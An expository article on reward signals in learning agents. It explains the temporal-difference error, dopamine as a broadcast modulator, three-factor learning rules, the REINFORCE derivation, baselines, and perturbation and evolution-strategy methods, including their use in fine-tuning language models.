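# Reward signals for learning agents: global scalar modulators and learned reward models

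## Reward functions, value estimates and teaching signals

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns what to do from a number, called the reward, that rates how things are going. Unlike in supervised learning, where every training example comes with its correct answer, the agent has to try actions and shift towards those that lead to more reward. Much of the difficulty is that rewards often come long after the actions that produced them. Computer scientists use this framework to train game-playing programs, robots and language models, and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe how animals learn from food and drink.

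A *global scalar modulator* is a single number that reaches every adjustable part of a learner unchanged and scales or reverses the changes under way there. Neuroscientists often describe the brain chemical dopamine this way. A *learned reward model* is a function that engineers fit to human or machine judgements and then use as the reward for training another system. One system can have both, because the reward model produces an evaluation and the modulator carries it through the learner.

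### An animal, a tone and a drop of juice

An animal sits in front of a spout. Now and then a tone sounds, and a moment later, if the animal licks, it gets a drop of juice.

The *agent* is whatever learns and makes the decisions, here the animal, and the *environment* is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent is in some *state* (silence, or a tone that has just sounded), takes an *action* (lick, or don't), receives a reward and enters a new state. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, which sets out the standard formalism, treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. An animal's muscles and sense organs therefore belong to the environment, and so does the machinery that computes its reward, even though that machinery is inside its skull. The reward must be outside the agent's control because it defines the task.

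A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually expressed as probabilities. An untrained animal might lick one time in ten whether or not it has heard a tone. After training, it licks nearly every time the tone sounds and hardly ever in silence. Learning here means the change from the first policy to the second.

The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to what the agent does or brings about. In the example, it gives 1 for a drop of juice and 0 for everything else. A state can be a long list of sensor readings and an action a long list of motor commands, but the reward at each step is always one number. This convention rests on the "reward hypothesis", a rather bold claim that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of such numbers over time. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* supports the hypothesis by pointing to how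 many tasks researchers have managed to write down this way, which is better evidence that the convention is convenient than that the hypothesis is true.

What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the total reward from now on. Most formulations apply *discounting*, so that later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward on the next step, R₂ the one after, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, juice on the next step counts as 1 and juice two steps after that counts as 0.81. With γ = 0, only the next reward matters. Any γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite when the task never ends. For example, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

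Discounting changes what an agent learns. One of the chapter's exercises describes a robot that gets +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement, because every escape earns exactly 1, whether it took five steps or five thousand. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a five-step escape is worth about 0.66 and a twenty-step escape about 0.14, which gives the robot an incentive to escape quickly. Designers often get the same effect by giving a reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze.

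The *value* of a state is the return an agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. The agent has to learn a *value estimate*, written V(s) for a state s, and the part of a learning system that does this is commonly called the *critic*. One way to learn V is to wait until each trial is over and average the returns that followed each state. A quicker way uses the fact that the return equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state onwards. A good value estimate should therefore agree with the next reward plus the discounted estimate one step later, and the agent can check this without waiting for the trial to end.

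### The reward prediction error

The size of the disagreement is the *reward prediction error*, also called the temporal-difference error and written δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent has just received reward r and moved from state s to state s′. The first two terms together are the new, better-informed estimate of the value of s, and the last term is the old estimate.

Suppose the animal's value estimate on hearing the tone is 0.6, and nothing else happens in the trial after juice is due, so V(s′) = 0. If the juice arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − 0.6 = +0.4. If it doesn't, δ = 0 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. The learner then updates its estimate by adding αδ to V(s), where α is a small step size. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.64 if the juice arrives and falls to 0.54 if it doesn't.

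An estimate of 0.6 is correct if licking brings juice on six trials in ten. Each rewarded trial then produces an error of +0.4 and each unrewarded trial an error of −0.6, so the average error is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. The estimate stays near 0.6, although every trial still produces an error. If the juice always comes, the estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.64 to 0.676 and on towards 1, and the error shrinks towards zero.

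Neuroscientists often use a shorter version of the formula, which *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* gives as "reward received minus reward predicted". The two versions give the same result when the juice arrives, because nothing of value follows it, but different results when the tone sounds. During the silence before the tone, V(s) is about 0, because most silent moments lead only to more silence and the animal expects almost no reward soon. The tone raises the estimate to 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the full formula gives δ = 0 + 0.54 − 0 = +0.54 before any juice arrives. The short version gives 0, because the animal neither received nor predicted any reward at that instant. The term γV(s′) therefore lets a learner learn from a promising cue as soon as it appears. If a light regularly came on before the tone, the light would acquire value from the tone, just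 as the tone did from the juice.

### Reward, value and teaching signal can come apart

A *teaching signal* is the quantity used to change the learner's parameters (its adjustable numbers, such as the strengths of connections in a network). In the simplest learners it is the reward itself, but most algorithms first subtract some expectation from the reward, and δ is the standard example. A positive δ raises the value estimate of the state just left, and in many systems it also makes the action just taken more likely in future.

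The table shows four moments in the juice example, with γ = 0.9. The tone is either new to the animal or fully learned, meaning juice has followed it every time and V has reached 1.

| Moment | Reward r | V(s) | V(s′) | Error δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives with no warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| A fully learned tone breaks the silence | 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.9 |
| Juice arrives after that tone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
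| No juice arrives after that tone | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the third row, which matters most, the juice is still a reward. The reward function gives it a 1, it counts towards the return, and the animal drinks it. But because the reward is fully predicted, δ is zero and no parameter changes. The second row, by contrast, has a large teaching signal and no reward.

Psychologists studying animals had reached a similar conclusion. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* describes it as a central tenet of animal learning theory that presenting a cue and a reward close together in time is not enough for learning, because the reward must also be unexpected. An effect called blocking illustrates this. Experimenters train an animal until a tone fully predicts juice, then switch on a light together with the tone and keep giving juice. The light is now a perfectly reliable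 sign of juice, but the animal learns little about it. This makes sense if the animal's total prediction is the sum of what each cue contributes. The tone already contributes 1, the light contributes 0 and the juice is worth 1, so there is no prediction error to increase the light's contribution.

A state's value can also differ from its reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with an agent that moves at random over a five-by-five grid, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for bumping into the edge. One square gives a reward of 10 but has a value of only 8.8, because it sends the agent to a spot where it is likely to hit the edge. A second square gives a reward of 5 and sends the agent somewhere safer, and its value is 5.3. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists confusing reward with value as the first of its practical pitfalls.

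Changing every reward can leave the teaching signal unchanged. Suppose a task never ends and we add 5 to the reward at each step. With γ = 0.9, the value of every state rises by 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. Once the value estimates have caught up, δ gains 5 from the reward and 45 from γV(s′) but loses 50 from V(s), so it stays the same. This doesn't work for tasks that end, because a bonus at each step rewards the agent for prolonging the task, and a maze robot that received +5 per step would do best to stay in the maze.

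The phrase "the reward signal" is therefore ambiguous, and much loose talk about brains and machines relies on that ambiguity. Showing that a quantity rises with juice doesn't establish whether it is r, V or δ. The unexpected juice in the first row of the table can't distinguish r from δ, because both equal 1.

### Source and delivery

Evaluations also differ in *source* and *delivery*, which are independent of each other. The source may be a fixed rule or something that was itself learned. The delivery may be a single number for everything the learner did, or different numbers for different steps and different parts of the learner. Examples exist for all four combinations.

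| | One number for everything | Specific to parts or steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed source** | A game score: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 otherwise | Hand-written step rewards: a walking robot earns reward at each step in proportion to its forward motion |
| **Learned source** | A reward model that gives one score to a whole answer from a language model | A learned step-scorer that rates each step of a worked solution |

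The learned reward model in the bottom row, typically trained on people's preferences between answers, is easy to confuse with a value estimate. Both are learned functions that turn a situation into a number, and engineers may build both from the same kind of neural network. But a value estimate predicts reward, while a reward model supplies it. Incoming reward corrects the value estimate. If V is too high, δ is negative and lowers it. If the reward model overrates a bad answer, however, the learner computes δ from the inflated reward, the value estimate adjusts to predict more inflated rewards, and the policy drifts towards similar bad answers. Nothing inside the loop detects the mistake. A badly written fixed rule causes the same problem, so both rows of the table are vulnerable, though they differ in who can make the error and when.

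The table's columns also do not distinguish between two senses of "specific". A signal can be specific in time or specific to a part of the learner, and the two examples on the right are specific only in time. The walking robot gets a new number at each step, but that single number does not indicate which of the robot's thousands of parameters deserve credit. The learning algorithm has to convert the reward into changes to individual parameters, and artificial systems mostly do this with a method that has no counterpart in the table.

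Backpropagation runs a neural network forwards to get an output, then works backwards layer by layer, using the chain rule to calculate how much a small change in each parameter would alter the quantity the designers want to raise or lower. Training then changes each parameter in proportion to its own effect on that quantity.

Ordinary deep reinforcement learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, starts from a scalar reward but still relies on backpropagation. In one common form, each parameter changes by the product of the step size α, δ, and the derivative of the log-probability of the action just taken with respect to that parameter. If α = 0.1 and δ = +0.4, a parameter whose derivative is 2 goes up by 0.08, and one whose derivative is −0.5 goes down by 0.02. The changes differ in size and direction even though δ is the same for both. So a learner that receives a scalar reward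 may still have more than a scalar to learn from. A program that learns a board game only from wins and losses belongs in the top left cell of the table, but each of its parameters still receives its own learning signal.

Certain neurons in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine over very wide areas of the brain, where, among other effects, it influences how connections between neurons change. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* summarizes recordings in which these neurons respond with a burst of activity when a reward is better than predicted, do not respond when it is fully predicted, and respond with a dip in activity when it is worse than predicted. This pattern makes dopamine the usual biological candidate for a broadcast δ.

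A broadcast δ supplies only one of the factors in the calculation above. Backpropagation computed the derivative, which made the two parameters move differently, in a backward pass through the whole network. A learner without this pass needs a substitute for the derivative at each connection. Proposals called three-factor rules build one from recent activity on both sides of the connection.

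## How learning from one broadcast number works

In a neural network, w_ij is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. A global scalar modulator, M, has the same value at every connection it reaches, so Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018) write it without neuron indices in the equations of *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*.

The definition also allows a connection to combine M only with information already present at that connection, namely the recent activity of the two neurons it joins and its own strength. Without this limit, almost any learning algorithm would qualify. Because M is the same everywhere, any difference in how much two connections change must come from local information.

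### The three-factor rule

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when the sending neuron repeatedly helps to make the receiving neuron fire. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (Tyulmankov, 2024) gives the simplest formula for the change in the connection's strength as Δw = η · x · y, where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron and η (eta) is a learning rate. This rule strengthens every connection whose two neurons are active together, including those that have just led an animal into a dead end.

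A three-factor rule holds the change back until M arrives:

Δw = η · M · e

Here e is the connection's *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent joint activity. It builds up and decays according to

de/dt = x · g(y) − e/τ

where g(y) is some function of the receiving neuron's state and τ (tau) sets how fast the trace fades. When both neurons are active, the first term raises e. When they fall silent, the second term shrinks it, to 37% of its value after τ seconds and to 14% after 2τ. The trace by itself changes nothing about how the network behaves.

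Suppose three connections have traces of 0.8, 0.1 and 0 when M = +0.5 arrives, with η = 0.1. They change by +0.04, +0.005 and 0. If M were −0.5, the same changes would be negative. No value of M raises the first connection and lowers the second. With any number of connections, the traces fix a single line along which the weights can move, and M determines only the direction and distance.

The choice of τ matters because rewards come late. Gerstner and colleagues describe a baby who reaches for a bottle of milk and succeeds on the third try. Suppose the three tries began three, two and one seconds before the milk arrived. With τ = 1 second, the successful try still has 37% of its trace, and the failed ones have 14% and 5%. With τ = 0.1 seconds, even the successful try has less than a ten-thousandth left, so the baby learns almost nothing. With τ = 10 seconds, the tries have 90%, 82% and 74%,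 so the failures get nearly as much credit as the success. Before anyone had measured these traces, theorists therefore expected them to last between about 0.2 and 2 seconds.

### Gate, rate and signed error

M can play three different roles in this formula.

As a *gate*, M is either 0 or 1. Connections change in the ordinary Hebbian way when M is 1 and do not change when it is 0. As a *rate*, M can be any number from zero upwards, and a larger M produces a larger change. A surprise signal could work this way, so that a strange scene affects memory much more than a familiar one. As a *signed error*, M can also be negative. A connection with a positive trace then weakens, so activity that a good outcome would have reinforced becomes less likely after a bad one.

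These roles are hard to tell apart in living tissue. *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* (Frémaux and Gerstner, 2016) reviews experiments on slices of rodent brain in which drugs that block dopamine receptors stopped connections from changing. This result fits a gate or a sliding scale equally well, because the experiments compared only two conditions, normal and blocked. The comparison also can't show what happens when dopamine falls below its usual level, which is what would reveal a signed error.

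The roles also differ in what they let a network learn. As a gate or a rate, M can control when a network learns, and if M rises with reward, the connections active before a reward will strengthen. But neither role lets M weaken a connection in response to a bad outcome. A learner that has to abandon bad actions needs either a signed M or some other way to weaken connections.

### Deriving REINFORCE for one unit

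In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) proved that sending the same signed number to every unit improves performance for a broad class of learning rules, which he named REINFORCE. The proof for a single unit takes only a few lines.

The unit receives inputs x_j through connections of strength w_j. It adds them up to get s = Σ w_j x_j and turns the sum into a probability:

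p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here e is the constant 2.718…, not the trace. The unit then fires (y = 1) with probability p and stays silent (y = 0) otherwise. A reward r follows. Let r₁ be the average reward when the unit fires and r₀ the average when it doesn't.

The expected reward is p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀. *Unbiased Weight Maximization* starts from the same expression for a unit without inputs, and the conclusion there is common sense: *Unbiased Weight Maximization* (2023) has the unit fire more if firing earns more. To find out how much more, we need the slope of the expected reward with respect to w_j. A small rise in w_j raises s by x_j times as much, and a small rise in s raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

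slope = (r₁ − r₀) · p(1 − p) · x_j

The unit can't calculate this directly. On any one trial it either fires or stays silent, so it never sees r₁ and r₀ together.

Williams's rule uses only what the unit does see:

Δw_j = α · (r − b) · (y − p) · x_j

α is again the step size, and b is the baseline, the level the reward is compared with. The factor (y − p) · x_j is the derivative, with respect to w_j, of the log-probability of what the unit just did. It equals (1 − p) · x_j if the unit fired and −p · x_j if it didn't. Williams called this factor the "characteristic eligibility".

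To get the average change, weight each case by how often it happens. With probability p the unit fires, and the change (leaving out α) is (r₁ − b)(1 − p)x_j on average. With probability 1 − p it stays silent, and the change is (r₀ − b)(−p)x_j. Together:

p(1 − p)x_j · [(r₁ − b) − (r₀ − b)] = p(1 − p)x_j · (r₁ − r₀)

This is exactly the slope. The baseline b cancels whatever its value, as long as it does not depend on what the unit did on this trial.

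The result is a three-factor rule in which M is r − b, the sending neuron supplies x_j and the receiving neuron supplies y − p. The rule also works in a network of any size, because r₁ and r₀ are averages over everything else that affects the reward, including what the other units do. If all the units share the same α, their combined changes follow, on average, the slope of the expected reward for the whole network. The changes on a single trial can be far from that slope, since a unit gets credit for successes it had nothing to do with, and this slows learning as networks grow.

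When the reward comes only at the end of an episode, each connection needs to keep only a running total of its values of (y − p) · x_j, which it multiplies by r − b at the end. Williams found this version "especially slow", which he attributed to it spreading credit evenly over all past steps. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2013) instead uses an eligibility trace like the one above, a running total that shrinks by a factor γ at every step, so that recent actions get most of the credit. The estimates become less noisy, but they are no longer right on average because the shrinking total gives too little credit to early actions whose effects come late.

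### What the baseline does

The baseline doesn't change the average update, but it reduces the noise around that average. Consider a unit with a single input x = 1 that fires with probability p = 0.5. It receives a reward of 11 if it fires and 10 if it doesn't, so the slope is 0.25.

| Baseline | Change if the unit fires | Change if it stays silent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 11 × 0.5 = +5.5 | 10 × (−0.5) = −5 | +0.25 |
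| b = 10.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 | (−0.5) × (−0.5) = +0.25 | +0.25 |

Without a baseline, the unit takes large steps in opposite directions, and only the small difference between them is useful. A baseline of b = 10.5 makes every trial move the unit by the right amount.

The noise can also change where the unit ends up. When b = 0 and rewards are always positive, each output becomes more likely after the unit produces it. After a run of silent trials, the unit may fire so rarely that it almost never receives the larger reward for firing. Williams notes that such a unit has a real chance of settling on the worse output, whereas with any baseline between the two rewards, every update moves it towards the better one. His theorem does not rule out this outcome because it describes only the average step.

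Most people use the average reward as the baseline, although it isn't quite the best for a single choice between two actions. Weaver and Tao restate Peter Dayan's finding that the least noisy baseline weights each action's reward by the probability of the *other* action. If the unit above fires with probability 0.9, the average reward is 10.9, but Dayan's baseline is 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.1. With 10.1, the change is +0.09 whether the unit fires or not. With 10.9, it is +0.01 when the unit fires and +0.81 when it doesn't. Dayan's baseline sped up learning only slightly in his simulations, and it is harder to estimate than the average reward. For tasks with delayed rewards, Weaver and Tao showed that the best constant baseline approaches the average reward as γ approaches 1. In a small three-state test problem, the best constant baseline rose from about 0.6 of the average reward at γ = 0.4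 to nearly all of it at γ = 0.99.

Other three-factor rules require a baseline. The average of M · e equals the covariance of M and e plus the product of their averages. The covariance is the useful part, because it's positive when a connection tends to be eligible on the trials that turn out well. The product of the averages is a drift unrelated to which actions worked. In REINFORCE the drift is zero, because y − p averages zero for any input. The plain Hebbian product x · y doesn't average zero, so the drift disappears only if M averages zero.

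Frémaux and Gerstner show that a learner with more than one task needs M to average zero within each task. Suppose an animal alternates between a task with an average reward of 1 and another with an average reward of 0.2, and subtracts its overall average of 0.6 from the reward in both. In the first task, M averages +0.4, so the animal strengthens whatever it did there, right or wrong. In the second, M averages −0.4, so it weakens even its best actions. It therefore needs a separate expectation for each task. A critic's value estimate V(s) goes further and provides one for each state.

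### Adding noise and keeping what helped

The factor y − p measures how far the unit's action departed from its average behaviour. REINFORCE is therefore a kind of trial and error, in which random departures become more likely if they precede an unusually good reward. The same idea works in networks whose units don't choose at random, if we add randomness.

Take any set of adjustable quantities and add a small random number ε_k (epsilon) to each, with mean 0 and variance σ². The score S then changes by roughly

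ΔS ≈ g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + g₃ε₃ + …

where g_k is the slope of the score with respect to quantity k. Multiply ΔS by one of the noise values, say ε₁, and average over many draws. The terms containing the other noise values average to zero, because they are independent of ε₁. What remains is g₁σ². Dividing by σ² gives the slope g₁, although all we observed was a single score.

For example, suppose two quantities have slopes of 2 and −0.5. If both get noise of +0.01, the score rises by 0.015 and learning raises both quantities, which is wrong for the second. If the second gets −0.01 instead, the score rises by 0.025 and learning correctly lowers the second. The slope estimates from each draw are off, but the errors cancel over all four combinations of signs, so the estimates average exactly 2 and −0.5.

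*Weight perturbation* applies this to the connection strengths. *Node perturbation* instead adds the noise to each unit's summed input and multiplies the result by x_j, since a change in w_j affects the sum in proportion to x_j. Estimates are less noisy when fewer quantities vary at once, and a network of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each has a million connections but only 1,000 summed inputs. García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025) prefer noise on the units for this reason in *Noise-based reward-modulated learning*.

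*Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Dalm, van Gerven and Ahmad, 2026) describes running the network on an input without noise, running it again with noise on every unit, and comparing the second loss (an error score, where lower is better) with the first as a baseline. Every connection then moves in the direction of its unit's noise if the noise lowered the loss, and in the opposite direction if the noise raised it.

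Each unit has to store its own noise, but in the unit's activity that noise is mixed with disturbances from noisy units earlier in the network. Dalm and colleagues therefore also tried a version that uses the whole difference in a unit's activity between the two runs, which is easier to measure. However, these differences are not independent across neighbouring units, and the unwanted terms cancelled because of independence. The only version they prove to be correct on average perturbs one layer at a time.

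*Evolution strategies*, in the form common in machine learning, are weight perturbation applied to many copies of a network. Each copy gets its own random change to all the parameters, runs for a whole episode and receives one score. The algorithm then shifts the original network's parameters by the average of the random changes, each weighted by how its copy scored relative to the rest. Because each copy's noise stays the same throughout the episode, the algorithm doesn't need a trace of what happened at each step.

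| Method | What varies at random | What the learner must store until the score arrives |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Each unit's output | (y − p) · x_j for each connection, summed over steps if the reward is delayed |
| Node perturbation | Each unit's summed input | Each unit's noise and inputs, and the score without noise |
| Weight perturbation | Each connection strength | Each connection's noise, and the score without noise |
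| Evolution strategies | The full set of parameters, once per copy | Each copy's noise, or the random seed that regenerates it, and its score |

Some methods need more than one broadcast number. García Fernández and colleagues broadcast a reward prediction error, which is the reward minus a running average of recent rewards. Their rule also uses ρ (rho), which measures how much the noise changed the log-probability of the action the network took. ρ depends on the output of the whole network, so no single connection can compute it. When the reward is immediate, the system can multiply the two numbers and broadcast the product. When the reward is delayed, every connection needs ρ at each step to build its trace, and then the prediction error at the end. García Fernández and colleagues describe the contents of the trace as local information, which is true of everything in it except ρ.

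### Applying the definition to hard cases

For a language model trained with a reward model, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes the update as α(r − b)e, just as Williams did, where r combines the reward model's score with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Every parameter receives the same factor r − b, but it doesn't qualify as a global scalar modulator because e isn't local. Backpropagation computes e, and for a parameter in an early layer, e depends on the strengths of connections in all the later layers.

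Williams had already described this arrangement, in which only the output units behave randomly and backpropagation can calculate the eligibilities of all the connections behind them. The average change still follows the slope of the expected reward, as it does in a network where every unit is random and uses only local information. The two networks differ in how the learner obtains e, and therefore in how noisy e is.

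Dopamine poses a different problem because it doesn't reach the whole brain. Gerstner and colleagues acknowledge that "global" is a loose word here, since no neuromodulator reaches every region or every connection. M is better described as global with respect to a particular set of connections. It has no effect on connections outside that set, which either stay as they are or learn by some other rule. Whether a signal is global is also a matter of degree. If two regions receive numbers that vary independently, the brain has two modulators. There could be ten or ten thousand, and if every neuron received a separate number, the signal would be as detailed as the one that backpropagation delivers to each unit.

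Connections may also respond differently to the same signal. According to Frémaux and Gerstner, the type of dopamine receptor on a neuron affects how its connections change. Even if each connection multiplies M by its own fixed sensitivity c, which may be negative, the broadcast still contains only one number, because c is local to the connection and was set before the signal arrived.

Finally, a network can generate its own modulator. In *Backpropamine* (Miconi, Rawal and colleagues, 2020), each connection has a fixed part and a plastic part that changes while the network performs a task. One of the network's outputs is M, a number between −1 and 1. In the simpler version, M replaces the learning rate in a Hebbian rule. In the other, M multiplies an eligibility trace, as in the three-factor rule.

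One of their tasks resembles an experiment on animals. At the start of each episode, the program picks four random patterns and makes one of them the target. The network sees two patterns at a time and must answer whether the target was among them, earning +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. It has about 15 trials per episode to work out which pattern is the target. Networks with a modulator learned to do this, but networks with plastic connections and no modulator failed, as did networks without plastic connections.

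These networks meet the definition because it concerns how M is delivered, not where it comes from. Frémaux and Gerstner also require that neither of the two neurons at a connection generate M. The networks satisfy this too, because only the connections among the inner neurons are plastic and M comes from an output neuron. M need not equal the reward. The network receives the reward from the previous step as an input, and Miconi and colleagues found that M responded to it in a complex way that changed over time.

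Between episodes, a second learning process, backpropagation, adjusts each connection's fixed strength and degree of plasticity, along with the connections that produce M, to increase the reward earned over an episode. The network can learn a new target from one broadcast number because backpropagation, which uses a separate signal for every parameter, has already trained it to produce a useful number.

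## Credit among parameters: how learning speed depends on network size

The usual objection to learning from one broadcast number is that it works less well as networks grow, because each unit's update mixes the effect of its own output with the effects of all the other units' outputs.

Suppose each unit in a network follows Williams's REINFORCE rule and has a single input of 1 and a firing probability of 0.5. One unit determines the reward, which is 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't. The other N units don't affect the reward. With a baseline of 0.5, the relevant unit's update (leaving out the step size) is +0.25 whether or not it fires, so it moves in the right direction on every trial. An irrelevant unit receives the same broadcast of +0.5 or −0.5, but its firing is independent of the sign, so its update is +0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability.

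After T trials, the relevant unit has moved by 0.25T, which is the signal. Each irrelevant unit has drifted by about 0.25√T, so the N irrelevant units together form a noise vector of length about 0.25√(TN). The signal equals the noise at T = N and is ten times as large at T = 100N.

The result is the same if every unit affects the reward. Suppose the reward is the number of units that fire, out of N + 1, and the baseline is the average reward. Each unit's update now contains +0.25 from its own output plus a random term of about 0.25√N from the others. Over T trials these add up to 0.25T and about 0.25√(TN), which are again equal at T = N.

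But in the first version, the relevant unit learned at full speed however large N was. The other units drifted, which did no harm because the reward didn't depend on them. The argument about large networks is mostly about how much harm this drift does.

### A speed limit in linear networks

In *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, Werfel, Xie and Seung calculated exactly how fast a simple network learns. Its n inputs connect directly to its m outputs, and it learns from random examples to imitate a "teacher" network of the same shape. They compared gradient descent, which uses the exact slope of the error, with node perturbation, which adds noise to each output unit, and weight perturbation, which adds noise to each connection.

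| Method | Largest learning rate that works | Share of error left after one example, at the best rate | Examples needed to remove 63% of the error, n = 20 and m = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2/(n + 2) | 1 − 1/n | 20 |
| Node perturbation | 2/((m + 2)(n + 2)) | 1 − 1/(mn) | 500 |
| Weight perturbation | 2/((mn + 2)(n + 2)) | 1 − 1/(mn²) | 10,000 |

Node perturbation is slower than gradient descent by a factor of m, the number of outputs, and weight perturbation is slower by a factor of mn, where n is the number of inputs. Each factor is the number of independent noise values the method uses, one per output for node perturbation and one per connection for weight perturbation. Varying one connection at a time doesn't speed up learning, because each step could be about mn times larger but the learner would have mn connections to work through.

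These formulas assume that the network is linear, that some set of weights solves the task perfectly, and that the inputs vary equally in all directions. The last assumption means that moving the weights away from the solution in any direction increases the error. Werfel and colleagues call this a worst case "of sorts" and expect perturbation methods to do better on problems with fewer effective dimensions.

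Werfel and colleagues also found that all three methods learn equally fast if they share a sufficiently small learning rate. A tiny step at right angles to the gradient hardly changes the error, so only the part of each update that lies along the gradient has much effect. In a nonlinear network with ten units in each layer, the three learning curves coincided at a learning rate of 0.0004. Weight perturbation failed at 0.004, and both perturbation methods failed at 0.04. The noise therefore limits how fast the perturbation methods can learn, but it matters less at smaller learning rates. The paper adds that node perturbation can keep up with gradient descent in very large networks with few outputs, although it cites only a private communication for this.

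### Depth, and a very long training run

In deeper networks, the random drift of the weights can also make learning unstable. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) summarises an analysis of node perturbation by Hiratani and colleagues (2022), who found an instability that arises when the network cannot match its target exactly. The error then never reaches zero, so the random updates continue and the weights keep diffusing. Hiratani and colleagues found that normalisation helps to stabilise learning.

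Inoue's experiments test how far longer training can close the gap between weight perturbation and backpropagation. They use MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, which has roughly 80,000 parameters. After ten passes through the training images, weight perturbation classified 90.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.4% for backpropagation. After 450,000 updates on batches of 4,000 images, or 30,000 passes through the training set, weight perturbation reached about 96.8%.

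So the low accuracies in earlier work came from short training runs and small batches, not from a limit on what a single broadcast number can teach a network of this size. Depth caused more trouble. A network with five hidden layers reached only 73.1% after ten passes, and in a longer run with batches of 4,000 it improved for a while and then collapsed. The runs come from Inoue's 2023 master's thesis, and the run logs and code are not public, so others can't easily check the curves.

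### Thirty copies of a language model

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters with evolution strategies, the form of weight perturbation that scores whole copies of a network. This is surprising if 80,000 parameters need 30,000 passes, because training billions would then seem impractical.

In each round, their program scores 30 noisy copies of the model on a batch of problems. The noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.001. Every copy always picks its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so the scores differ only because of the noise in the parameters. The program rescales the 30 scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then uses the same 30 numbers to update every parameter.

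The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, solved 10.0% of the puzzles before training and 60.5% after training with evolution strategies. It reached 32.5% with GRPO, a standard method that scores each answer against other answers to the same problem and uses backpropagation. The current version of the paper adds better GRPO baselines, which reached 37.8% and 43.8%, reducing the lead from 28 points to 16.7. Evolution strategies came first on all seven models tested, but this was the largest lead over the best competitor, and the smallest was 0.9 points. On a set of harder mathematics benchmarks, Qiu and colleagues claim only that their method is competitive.

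### Why so few copies might be enough

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the Countdown experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model came close to its best score after about 200 rounds, or 6,000 scored copies. The formula for the signal-to-noise ratio in the opening example, √(T/N), gives √(6,000/1,500,000,000) = 0.002 here. The model improved even though, by this measure, the random part of the total change was about 500 times longer than the useful part.

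A short calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose the score curves downwards, with curvature h, in D directions and is flat in all the others, and that its slope g lies within those D directions. An update from one random perturbation, with step size α, raises the score on average by α|g|². The noise in the update also carries the model sideways, and in the curved directions this costs ½α²h(D + 2)|g|² on average. The gain exceeds the cost only if

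α < 2 / (h(D + 2))

This limit has the same form as those in the table, where every direction was curved and D was m or mn. In general, D is the number of directions that affect the score, not the total number of parameters. If a pretrained model has 3 billion parameters but a task depends on only a thousand directions in parameter space, the speed limit is the same as for a thousand-dimensional problem.

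Nobody has measured D for these models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that small populations may work because language models have low "intrinsic dimensionality". Earlier work found that fine-tuning succeeds even when confined to relatively few directions.

Some indirect evidence supports the idea that pretraining leaves a model with few parameter directions that matter. If it does, training from scratch should need large populations. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) found this for a language model in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, using up to 1,048,576 copies per update. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* reports that larger language models need smaller populations than smaller ones do, the opposite of what one would expect from their parameter counts.

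Using a million copies is practical only because the noise for each copy is built from relatively few random numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of weights, ordinary noise requires 16.8 million random numbers per copy. Sarkar and colleagues instead multiply a column of 4,096 random numbers by a row of 4,096, so they need only 8,192. Each resulting matrix is a very restricted kind of noise, but the average over many copies doesn't have this restriction. Their model, which calculates entirely in integers, predicted held-out text slightly better than a Transformer trained by backpropagation (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better). The two models have different designs, so the difference may not be due to the learning methods.

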